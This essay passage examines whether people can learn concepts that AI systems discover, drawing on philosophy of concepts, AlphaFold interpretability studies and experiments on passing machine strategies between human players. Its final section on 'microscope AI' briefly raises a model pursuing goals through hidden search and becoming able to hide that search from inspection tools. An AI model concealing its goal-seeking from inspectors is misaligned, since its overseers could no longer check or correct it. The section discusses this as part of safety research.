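Davidson does accept that translation can partly fail, since one language may have a word that no word or phrase in another matches. We can recognise such a gap because the two languages share so much else. A machine-only concept in chess would be a gap of this kind, so Davidson's argument doesn't rule it out. A teacher can also start from the common ground, since anyone can point to the positions where AlphaZero's choice differs from a grandmaster's.

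Davidson denies that such gaps reveal a separate way of thinking, because we never have to conclude that two speakers differ in their concepts and not just in their beliefs. This makes it hard to count concepts that only machines have. When AlphaZero pushes a pawn that a grandmaster would leave alone, it may have a concept that the grandmaster lacks, or it may weigh a familiar one differently.

### Learning a concept one cannot yet express

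*On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) discusses in detail a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about how anyone learns a new concept. Suppose all learning consists of forming guesses and checking them, and learners can build guesses only from concepts they already have. Most simple concepts, such as *dog*, don't seem to be combinations of simpler ones. Nobody could then form the right guess about what "dog" means without already having the concept. Fodor concluded that people are born with nearly all the concepts that simple words express, although the *Oxford English Dictionary* contains more than 500,000 of them.

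The same problem applies to a grandmaster studying AlphaZero's puzzles. If the idea the puzzles have in common isn't a combination of ideas the player already has, the player can't even guess what it is.

Susan Carey, a psychologist, replies that much learning doesn't involve choosing between hypotheses. For example, young indigo buntings, songbirds that migrate by the stars, watch the night sky turn and store the pattern of stars around the point that stays still. When researchers made the sky in a planetarium turn around a different point, the birds later treated that point as north. Similarly, someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can simply store the idea of "that kind of animal", without a definition.

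Kangaroos are easy to learn about because the new concept fits into people's existing idea of kinds of animals. For harder cases, Carey proposes a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. For example, children learn to recite the number words in order before they know what most of them mean, which gives them a structure to fill in. They learn the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" one at a time, and eventually realise that each later word means one more than the word before it. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, says that this process requires external symbols, such as words or mathematical notation.

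In *Innate and Learned*, Georges Rey (2014) objects that bootstrapping works only if the learner's mind could already express the new concept. Carey answers that the concepts a person can think with now are what matter, not the ones they might eventually have. She is right for the purpose of teaching, because a player who can use an idea today that they could not use last month has learned it, even if they were born with the capacity for it.

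Carey's account also supports giving a machine's concept a new name before anyone fully understands it, so that learners can use the name in exercises and learn its meaning as they go. But children learn numbers from adults who already have the concept, and Carey notes that many people never acquire the hardest concepts, even after years of teaching.

### Most rules have no short description

Mathematics gives a different reason to expect that some concepts are impossible for people to learn. Suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no facts about a case and gives a yes-or-no answer. The facts can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and a rule can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^1024 possible rules.

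Now suppose that people can learn only rules with a description of 200 bits or less, which is about 25 characters of plain computer text. The number of such descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^200 = 2^201 − 1.

Each one describes at most one rule, so the share of rules that people could learn is less than

2^201 / 2^1024 = 2^−823,

or fewer than one in 10^247. Even descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, almost as long as a full list of the 1,024 answers, would cover fewer than one rule in 8 million. Inventing new words doesn't get around this. A new word can shorten the description of some rules, but the number of short descriptions stays the same.

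However, nearly all of these rules are useless. In a typical one, the answers have no pattern, so someone who knew 1,023 of them would still have to guess the last. A machine could memorise such a rule but couldn't use part of it to solve new cases, which is what a concept is for. The regularities that AI systems find in games and nature are not random samples from all possible rules, because no system could learn them if they were.

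The serious candidates lie between these patternless rules and the ones that fit in a sentence. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion possible cases. Suppose the shortest description of a rule for them is a million bits long. That is less than a thousandth of the full list of answers, so the rule has a great deal of pattern. By a standard result in learning theory, a machine with enough computing power could learn the rule well enough to be right on at least 90% of new cases, with near certainty, from about

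(1,000,000 × ln 2) / 0.1 ≈ 7 million

random examples. But the description would be as long as a 20,000-word essay in which the reader could not predict a single character from the others. Nobody knows how many of the useful regularities in nature are like this.

### What a shorter rule can keep

People may not need the whole rule. Take an invented machine that answers yes or no from ten facts. It nearly always says yes when at least six of the facts are true, but there are 40 exceptions with no pattern. In 20 of them it says no despite six or more true facts, and in the other 20 it says yes with fewer. Describing an exception takes ten bits, one for each fact. If all 1,024 cases are equally common, a person's results depend on how much of the rule they learn:

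| What the person does | Exceptions to memorise | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | None | 638 (62%) |
| Answers yes if at least six facts are true | None | 984 (96%) |
| The same, with some exceptions | 10 (100 bits) | 994 (97%) |
| The same, with every exception | 40 (400 bits) | 1,024 (100%) |

One sentence gives 346 of the 386 possible improvements over always answering no, or about 90%. Memorising all the exceptions takes far more effort and adds only the remaining 10%.

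Similarly, in colon cancer, a feature that people can describe in a few words, tumour beside fat, had about 89% of the advantage over chance that Wulczyn and colleagues' network had. The feature's AUC was 0.16 above chance, and the network's was 0.18 above.

An approximate rule is much less useful when exceptions are common or a single mistake has serious consequences. Over a long series of decisions, even a low error rate makes at least one mistake likely. In the chess ending that Roycroft failed to master, a win can take 66 moves. A player who chose correctly 96% of the time would have about a 7% chance of making 66 correct choices in a row, although many mistakes in that ending only delay the win.

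### Memory, perception and time

Working memory limits how many new things a learner can combine at once. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four. But one item can combine several smaller ones. A chess master sees a castled king and the pawns in front of it as one item, where a beginner sees several pieces. Four items that each contain four groups of four pieces cover 64 pieces. So people can learn a very complex concept if they can learn it in stages.

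People can't learn a skill that consists of thousands of weak clues, each of which shifts the odds slightly. No small group of clues is worth learning by itself, and nobody can add up thousands of them in their head. The networks that identify race from X-rays may rely on clues like these.

People can often overcome the limits of their perception with instruments. McGinn points out that no species can perceive every property of things unaided, and that the invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as light. A thermal camera, for example, shows infrared radiation as visible colours. Ludwig and Mullainathan did something similar when they exaggerated the clues in defendants' faces until people noticed grooming, which is also visible in ordinary photographs.

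If a person needs an instrument to see a pattern, whether they use the concept themselves depends on what the instrument does. A pathologist with a microscope still judges what the cells mean, whereas a doctor who reads a risk score from a screen leaves that judgement to the machine.

Machines also gain experience much faster than people. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), people and machines worked on the same kind of puzzle, in which a player makes ten moves through a network of links that add or subtract points. In five minutes, people practised on six networks and machines on 1,000. The machines discovered that accepting losses early gives access to links worth 400 points each. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered this.

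People could nevertheless learn the strategy easily. In 15 other groups, three machines played in the first of five generations, and players in each later generation could copy someone from the previous one. All 15 groups picked up the strategy, and nine kept it through the fifth generation. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of players could describe it in writing. People's failure to find an idea is therefore poor evidence that they couldn't learn it. But the researchers designed this task so that the best strategy would fit in a sentence, and the experiment can't show how many machine concepts are that simple.

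An expert's time may be the tightest limit on learning from a long or complicated result. Reading a 17-million-line proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, without stopping to understand anything. People can learn from such a result only if someone finds a much shorter version or a part worth studying by itself.

### Has AlphaFold given people new ideas?

AlphaFold is a natural test of these limits because it predicts protein shapes far better than any person could. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with AlphaGo, whose successes changed how people play Go. They say AlphaFold's discoveries have not yet led to "novel human intuitions", and they present it as an example of a discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve. But they cite no evidence that people can't learn from it, and by saying "yet", they allow that people may still do so.

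AlphaFold provides no theory to study, and King notes that nobody can fully explain why it performs so well. But recent studies have found some recognisable ideas in models of this kind.

*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them, including OpenFold, a close copy of AlphaFold 2. The researchers studied how the models predict which of two common shapes a region of a protein takes: a helix, in which the chain coils, or a hairpin, in which it doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. They recorded a model's internal numbers for a protein with one shape and inserted them while the model was processing a protein with the other. In about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts, the model then predicted the first protein's shape in that region.

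Lu and colleagues changed one stage of processing at a time and found that the early stages pass on chemical information, such as which amino acids are charged and which tend to avoid water. Later stages represent how far apart the amino acids are.

They also found a concept vector for charge by subtracting the average representation of negatively charged amino acids from that of positively charged ones. Adding this vector to the representation of one half of a helical region and subtracting it from the other made all three models predict hairpins in some proteins, as if opposite charges had pulled the halves together. In one model, giving both strands of a hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) apart. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects.

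Charge, avoidance of water and distance are all in biology textbooks, so people can understand these parts of the models. But Lu and colleagues looked for concepts they could already name. *PairSAE* (2026) avoided this limitation by applying a sparse autoencoder to a related model, Boltz-2, and also linked the model's internal activity to structural concepts that people can interpret.

AlphaFold may also have learned things that its normal predictions don't show. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, tested this by damaging the network in a controlled way. He replaced the weights W in one stage after another with

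W′ = λ × (W, slightly blurred),

where λ is a number below 1 that weakens the weights, and blurring averages each weight with its neighbours. As the damage spread to more stages, the predicted structure of a small protein called ubiquitin gradually came apart. Its internal contacts broke in the same order as in laboratory experiments on the real protein. Random damage of equal size just produced broken chains.

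AlphaFold 2 seems to have learned something about which parts of a protein are most stable, at least for ubiquitin, although it was trained on finished structures and not for this task. The results for two other proteins were less encouraging. One can switch between two folds, and none of the five versions of AlphaFold 2 recovered the fold that the model normally misses. The other has no fixed shape, and each of the five versions gave a different result. Mehta also gave the network less information about related proteins than usual, because otherwise the damage had less effect.

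Biologists already knew the order in which ubiquitin's contacts break. If the method also worked on less-studied proteins, it could suggest new facts to check in the laboratory. To get a new concept, someone would still have to find a pattern that holds across many proteins.

These studies analysed the models and did not try to teach people anything, so they don't show that AlphaFold's discoveries are impossible to learn. Predicting a whole structure would be an unfair test of learning, because a protein can have thousands of atoms, and even a biologist who understood every principle of folding couldn't work out their positions in their head. A fairer test would use smaller questions, such as which contact will break first or whether changing one amino acid will turn a helix into a hairpin. Much of AlphaFold's skill may lie in a vast number of details that are easier to look up than to learn,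 but biologists could still learn any general principles it also contains.

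## Under what conditions is transfer reliable and useful?

People might learn a machine's concept and soon forget it, pass on a distorted version, or gain nothing from it. The best evidence on whether such learning lasts comes from Brinkmann and colleagues' network game, in which people learned from machines and then from one another.

### Five generations of players

Each network had 12 points and 30 links between them, worth from −50 to 400 points. Players could see only the links leading out of the point they had reached. Someone who avoided losses could collect up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in ten moves. To reach the links worth 400, a player first had to take at least three links that cost 50 points each. A player who did this at once could score up to

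3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations contained only people, and the other half began with three machines among the first eight players. The machines were small neural networks that had learned the game by trial and error. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. They watched that player solve four of the game's networks, copied the moves, and then tried each network themselves. Finally they solved four new networks alone, so memorising a path did not help, and the next generation could learn from these solutions.

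In the human-only populations, four people learned the best strategy after one person had discovered it. In the mixed populations, 90% of second-generation players chose a machine as their teacher. That generation scored 405 points more on average than its counterpart in the human-only populations. Players in the fifth generation had never seen a machine play, but they still had an advantage of 229 points (95% interval 72 to 407).

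Players in the human-only populations practised in the same way and also learned from earlier players, so practice alone can't explain the difference.

Brinkmann and colleagues counted a population as keeping the strategy if the best player in each generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so one successful player out of eight was enough. Nine of the 15 mixed populations met this standard, but the whole last generation averaged only about 1,815, which suggests that many players didn't use the strategy consistently. In the later generations, only 2.7% of players described the strategy in writing before watching anyone else play, compared with about 40% afterwards, so most of those who described it must have got the idea from their teachers.

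### Three conditions for a lasting change

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can permanently change what people do if it meets three conditions. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, because otherwise the machine adds nothing. They must be able to learn it and pass it on. It must also be visibly better, so that they choose to copy it. In their experiment, everyone could compare scores, and 87% of learners picked the highest scorer available.

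Brinkmann and colleagues needed ten rounds of pilot tests to design a task that people couldn't solve alone but could easily learn. In an early version, only four out of ten people could reproduce the strategy after seeing it demonstrated and reading an explanation. Most people could learn a later, simpler version, but some also found the strategy without help. The researchers then hid the parts of the network that players hadn't reached. They also removed the roughly 9% of networks in which avoiding losses scored better than seeking them, because these had confused people. In the last pilot, nine out of 20 people copied the strategy without error. The experiment therefore shows only that transfer can last when a strategy is hard to discover alone but easy to learn.

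An earlier experiment was less encouraging, because the benefit of watching an algorithm did not last as solutions passed from player to player. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, put players in chains of eight, and in half of the chains the second player was an algorithm. Each person watched the previous player's solution to a small network, then had 15 seconds to enter their own. On networks where avoiding large losses lowers the score, people who came directly after the algorithm gained about 31 extra points. The next person gained about 13, which could be chance, and later players gained nothing.

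People copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from human solutions with the same score. They didn't know which solutions came from an algorithm, so distrust of machines doesn't explain the gap. They were also less willing to copy large losses from other people. In this experiment, the researchers had tuned the algorithm to play only about as well as people, and learners couldn't choose a teacher or practise one strategy repeatedly. Either difference could explain why the benefit faded, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

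A simulation allowed Brinkmann and colleagues to change one condition at a time. If each attempt at an unfamiliar strategy succeeds with probability d, an agent that makes k such attempts finds it with probability

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ.

The simulated people made ten attempts each and spent only 1% of them on the unfamiliar strategy. The machines made many more, and some of them had no bias against it. With d set at one in 1,000 for illustration, the chances are:

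| Agent | Attempts | Share spent on the unfamiliar strategy | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Machine with a person's bias | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Unbiased machine | 1,000 | 50% | 39% |
| Unbiased machine | 100,000 | 50% | Almost 100% |

A machine that tries more often and with less prejudice can therefore make discoveries that people miss. But the strategy died out among the simulated people if they often failed to copy it, or if scores were too noisy to show which teacher was best. Choosing the right teacher mattered less when machines were present in every generation, since people could relearn the strategy after losing it. The researchers set the chance of successful copying, so the simulation shows what follows from the three conditions but can't show whether any real concept meets them.

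A scientific concept is much harder to learn than the rule in this game. Half of the participants finished the experiment in under 14 minutes, and they saw their scores immediately. Pathologists who learn a new warning sign can't find out within minutes whether it has made them better at predicting survival. Scientists also can't remove the 9% of cases where an idea fails, so they have to learn which cases those are.

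### Does the model use the concept?

Scores in the network game quickly showed whether a strategy worked. In other settings, researchers need to check several things separately, starting with whether the concept came from the model. They can find a pattern in a neural network's internal values that hardly affects its output, such as the measure of piece imbalance in AlphaZero's early layers.

Researchers can check for this error by strengthening or weakening the concept inside the network and seeing whether the answers change as predicted. They should also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance may alter the answers. This check is especially important for sparse autoencoder features, since many don't reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

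A concept can fail this check and still be worth learning. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations researchers work out after training can help people understand nature even when they miss details of the model. Pathologists can use tumour cells beside fat to predict survival whether or not the network represents them as a single concept. But if it doesn't, they can't safely use the feature to predict when the network will make a mistake.

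### Is it true beyond the training data?

A concept that a model really uses may work only because of how the model's data were collected. Suppose a hospital uses a new scanner for 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones. A model that learns to recognise the new scanner's images and calls those patients sick will be right 80% of the time, even on new patients from the same hospital. At a hospital that assigns scanners at random and where half of the patients are sick, it will be right only half the time.

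Anyone who studied that model closely could describe its concept correctly and still teach doctors something useless. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model may not work the way the phenomenon does, even if its predictions match what happens and an explanation matches the model. Researchers usually check only those two matches. For example, a faithful account of the network that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly would not have taught anyone Newton's law.

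In games, it is easy to check whether a concept holds outside the AI's training data, because the rules are the same everywhere. AlphaZero learned chess under the rules of every ordinary game, whereas a medical AI might learn patterns specific to one hospital or scanner. Researchers can also set up any position and play it out thousands of times. They still have to check whether a plan that works for AlphaZero suits a human player, who calculates less and faces opponents who make mistakes.

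Medical researchers can't give patients a particular kind of tumour to see what happens over the next five years, so most of the evidence comes from records that hospitals collected for other reasons. Nobody knows in advance which peculiarities of those records a model has picked up. Testing a concept at several hospitals rules out the peculiarities of a single hospital, but not the effects of practices that all the hospitals share. An experiment that changes the feature itself would be more convincing, but is often impossible or unethical.

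### Have different people learned the same concept?

People can study the same examples and improve by the same amount but learn different ideas. In the network game, one participant who had learned the strategy wrote "Take a loss for the first three moves". The person who discovered it without a machine described losing until a more valuable link appeared. Both rules lead to the same moves in a network where three losses are enough. If a network required four, someone following the first rule would stop too early. The second rule could still work there, for a score of 4 × (−50) + 6 × 400 = 2,200.

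Average scores hide such differences. Researchers should ask learners to classify new cases independently, including cases where the likely interpretations would give different answers. They can then measure agreement with kappa, as in the study where two pathologists scored the tumour adipose feature. Agreement on obvious cases is weak evidence that learners share a concept, because people with different ideas will often give the same answer.

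People can also agree on something false, so this check can't replace testing the concept on new data. Disagreement isn't always harmful, either. Physicists changed Feynman's diagrams to suit their own problems, and some of the new versions were useful. But if doctors at two hospitals use the same name for different signs, a study at the first hospital can mislead doctors at the second.

### Does it help on unfamiliar cases?

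Learners may pick up a habit that works only on problems like those in the lesson. In the final version of the network game, players could do well by taking every loss they met. That is a simpler idea than accepting a loss when later gains will repay it. The two can be told apart by making the game shorter, which leaves less time to earn back the losses. These are the highest possible scores if three losses are enough to reach the best links:

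| Moves in the game | Taking three losses first | Avoiding losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,650 | 2,000 |
| 7 | 1,450 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 1,050 | 1,200 |

In a six-move game, someone who has learned only the habit will still take the losses and score less than a cautious player, while someone who has the concept and knows what the links are worth can work out that the losses are no longer worth taking. Brinkmann and colleagues gave participants new networks but always ten moves, so their results can't show whether participants learned the habit or the concept.

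A good test should therefore include problems that look unfamiliar but require the concept, and problems that look familiar but don't require it. The circuit experiment included the first kind when learners moved on to water pipes.

The range of situations the test should cover depends on what the learner wants to do with the concept. A chess concept only needs to help with chess. If it fails in positions with fewer pieces, it may not apply there, and knowing where it applies is part of learning it.

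### Illusions of understanding

Learners' sense that they understand a concept is a poor substitute for these tests. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who trust AI tools may believe they understand more than they do. In one experiment they cite, people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better, although nobody had explained it to them. In other experiments, people who searched for explanations online mistook access to information for knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

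Scientists can make a similar mistake by treating a model that predicts well as an explanation. A learner could likewise mistake a fluent description of a machine's concept for an explanation. Some players in the network game confidently described strategies that were unrelated to good scores. One wrote, "Longer routes seemed to provide more options for success".

Messeri and Crockett also worry about what a whole field may overlook. Scientists might study only the questions that suit AI tools and believe they have covered every question. They might also treat a tool as neutral even though it reflects its data and the people who built it. For example, chess players who took all their new ideas from AlphaZero would never learn to exploit an opponent's tiredness, and they couldn't discover this gap by studying AlphaZero's games.

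Messeri and Crockett argue that more accurate AI would not solve the problem, because the problem is that people misjudge their own understanding. A more convincing system might even make it worse.

Messeri and Crockett's evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Most of the experiments they cite on false feelings of understanding tested online participants or students, and don't show how often working scientists are misled or how much it harms their research. They acknowledge that people also overestimate what they understand when they rely on human experts. In Go, openings became somewhat more varied after strong programs arrived, so learning from machines doesn't always narrow a field. In *Explainable AI and the Scientific Method*, Mengaldo (2024) sees disagreement between a model's principles and experts' views as a starting point for new research.

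Tests can detect an individual learner's illusion of understanding, because a person who only feels that they understand will do no better on new cases than someone who never had the lesson. But testing one concept can't show whether a field has stopped looking for other kinds of concepts. Messeri and Crockett sensibly recommend teams whose members have different training and backgrounds, though someone on the team must also have the time and money to pursue questions that the AI can't help with.

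### Why not just ask the machine?

Chess players can't consult a program during a tournament, so they can use its ideas only if they have learned them. Most doctors and scientists are allowed to consult a program while they work. If it is always available and more often right than they are, learning its concepts may seem a waste of time.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that people should still try to understand, even if AI becomes better at all the core tasks of research. They imagine an oracle that always gives correct answers but never explanations. It could provide a vaccine, but nobody could explain how the vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. In their view, science should leave people able to explain results, challenge them and keep working without a particular AI system.

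One reason to learn a concept is to do new research with it. The physicists who learned path identity from Melvin's design could rule out a class of experiments without running them. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that scientists may come to hold accurate theories that they can't argue about or extend, and won't know when those theories fail. This reason becomes weaker if machines can also extend the theories, so Heidari and Mohseni don't rely on it alone. They also think that understanding is valuable in itself, and that people can't decide together how to use science if they can't question its results.

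A second reason is to check the machine. Suppose a machine gets 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses right and a doctor who has learned its concept gets 90% right. If the doctor always follows their own judgement, accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. This is the strongest practical argument against using the human version of a concept. But the doctor could instead order a further test whenever the two disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in

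0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%

of cases. Both are wrong in only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases. Assuming that the further test is always right, errors fall from 5% to 0.5%.

But a doctor who learned the concept from the machine may share its mistakes. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor makes the same mistake in half of those, comparing their answers will miss errors in 2.5% of all cases. So a learned concept is most useful as a check when a person combines it with information the machine didn't use, such as a conversation with the patient.

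People may also want to keep their skills. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at finding errors, and they didn't save a significant amount of time. Heidari and Mohseni want new researchers to do the central parts of their work without AI until they are competent. This is a good argument for practising skills that people already have, but a weaker one for learning a machine-only concept, since nobody yet has that skill to lose.

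The case against learning is mostly that it takes time and money. If AI could find a cure years sooner, more people would die if we waited to understand it before using it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and the same is still true of lithium. Heidari and Mohseni accept such uses. They propose that scientists publish a result as "verified" once they have confirmed it and as "understood" only when people can explain, defend and challenge it. They admit that explaining results that already work takes money and time away from finding new ones.

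Another objection is that scientists have always relied on experts whose work they couldn't follow. Heidari and Mohseni answer that a human expert can respond to questions and take responsibility for mistakes, whereas nobody in the community understands an unexplained AI result. This answer is convincing, but it requires only that some people learn the concept. A field could train a few specialists in each important machine concept and let everyone else rely on them, which would take far less effort than teaching the whole profession.

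Even then, specialists couldn't study everything. Heidari and Mohseni would start with results whose failure would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect decisions about what science is for. These priorities seem right. A biologist who needs a predicted protein structure once can just look it up, but a rule that thousands of doctors use every day is worth learning even if it takes years, because a hidden mistake would harm many patients.

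### Microscope AI

Some AI safety researchers have proposed learning from AI systems as an alternative to letting them act. Evan Hubinger describes the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post about a researcher who studies the inside of neural networks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A microscope AI would only model data, whereas an agent takes actions to reach a goal. People would look inside the microscope AI, learn what it had learned and decide for themselves what to do. For example, Google Translate gives its users translations, while a microscope AI would give them all the knowledge of language that the program uses to translate.

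*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), also by Hubinger, divides the proposal into two steps. Researchers first train a model to predict some data and verify, with tools for inspecting networks, that it isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned. The hope is to gain much of the benefit of advanced AI without building a powerful system that might pursue the wrong goal.

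The first step may be impossible for the most useful models. Hubinger points out that a model that can identify the best action for someone probably has to search for good actions in some form. A model that predicts a grandmaster's next move may likewise need to search for strong moves. Researchers could avoid training models to answer such questions, but then they would learn less from the models. They would also have to detect any dangerous search before the model became able to hide it.

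The second step is to extract and teach concepts on a very large scale. Olah thought that with enough work people could translate a network into code they could read, though it might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He also expected networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks approached human ability, and then increasingly alien as they passed it. If so, the networks people could learn the most from would be the hardest to read. Hubinger suggests that an overseer with AI help might still be able to read such a network. That could make the network safer, but people would still have to learn its concepts before they could act on them.

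Agents would also be faster and cheaper for most work, and Olah himself thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with them. Hubinger is more hopeful about using it for a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's, where involving a person adds little to the cost. It would be no use for controlling a robot's hand or making millions of small decisions a day.

Scientists already use the idea in a more modest way, by looking inside models trained on scientific data. AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* applies this approach to biology, where it led to the discovery that DNA fragment length might help detect Alzheimer's disease. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that most scientists can't yet do this, because it takes expertise in machine learning, methods for studying networks and the science itself. Without that expertise, even a good model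 may be just one more thing they don't understand. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* warns that neuroscientists could end up with a model of the brain as mysterious to them as the brain itself.

Researchers who build the tools have become less ambitious too. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's team, like Lindsey's at Anthropic, turned to narrower problems where it can measure progress. Microscope AI could replace agents only if people could extract and learn most of the knowledge in a model, but a biologist looking for a new sign of disease needs just one idea from the model that laboratory experiments confirm.
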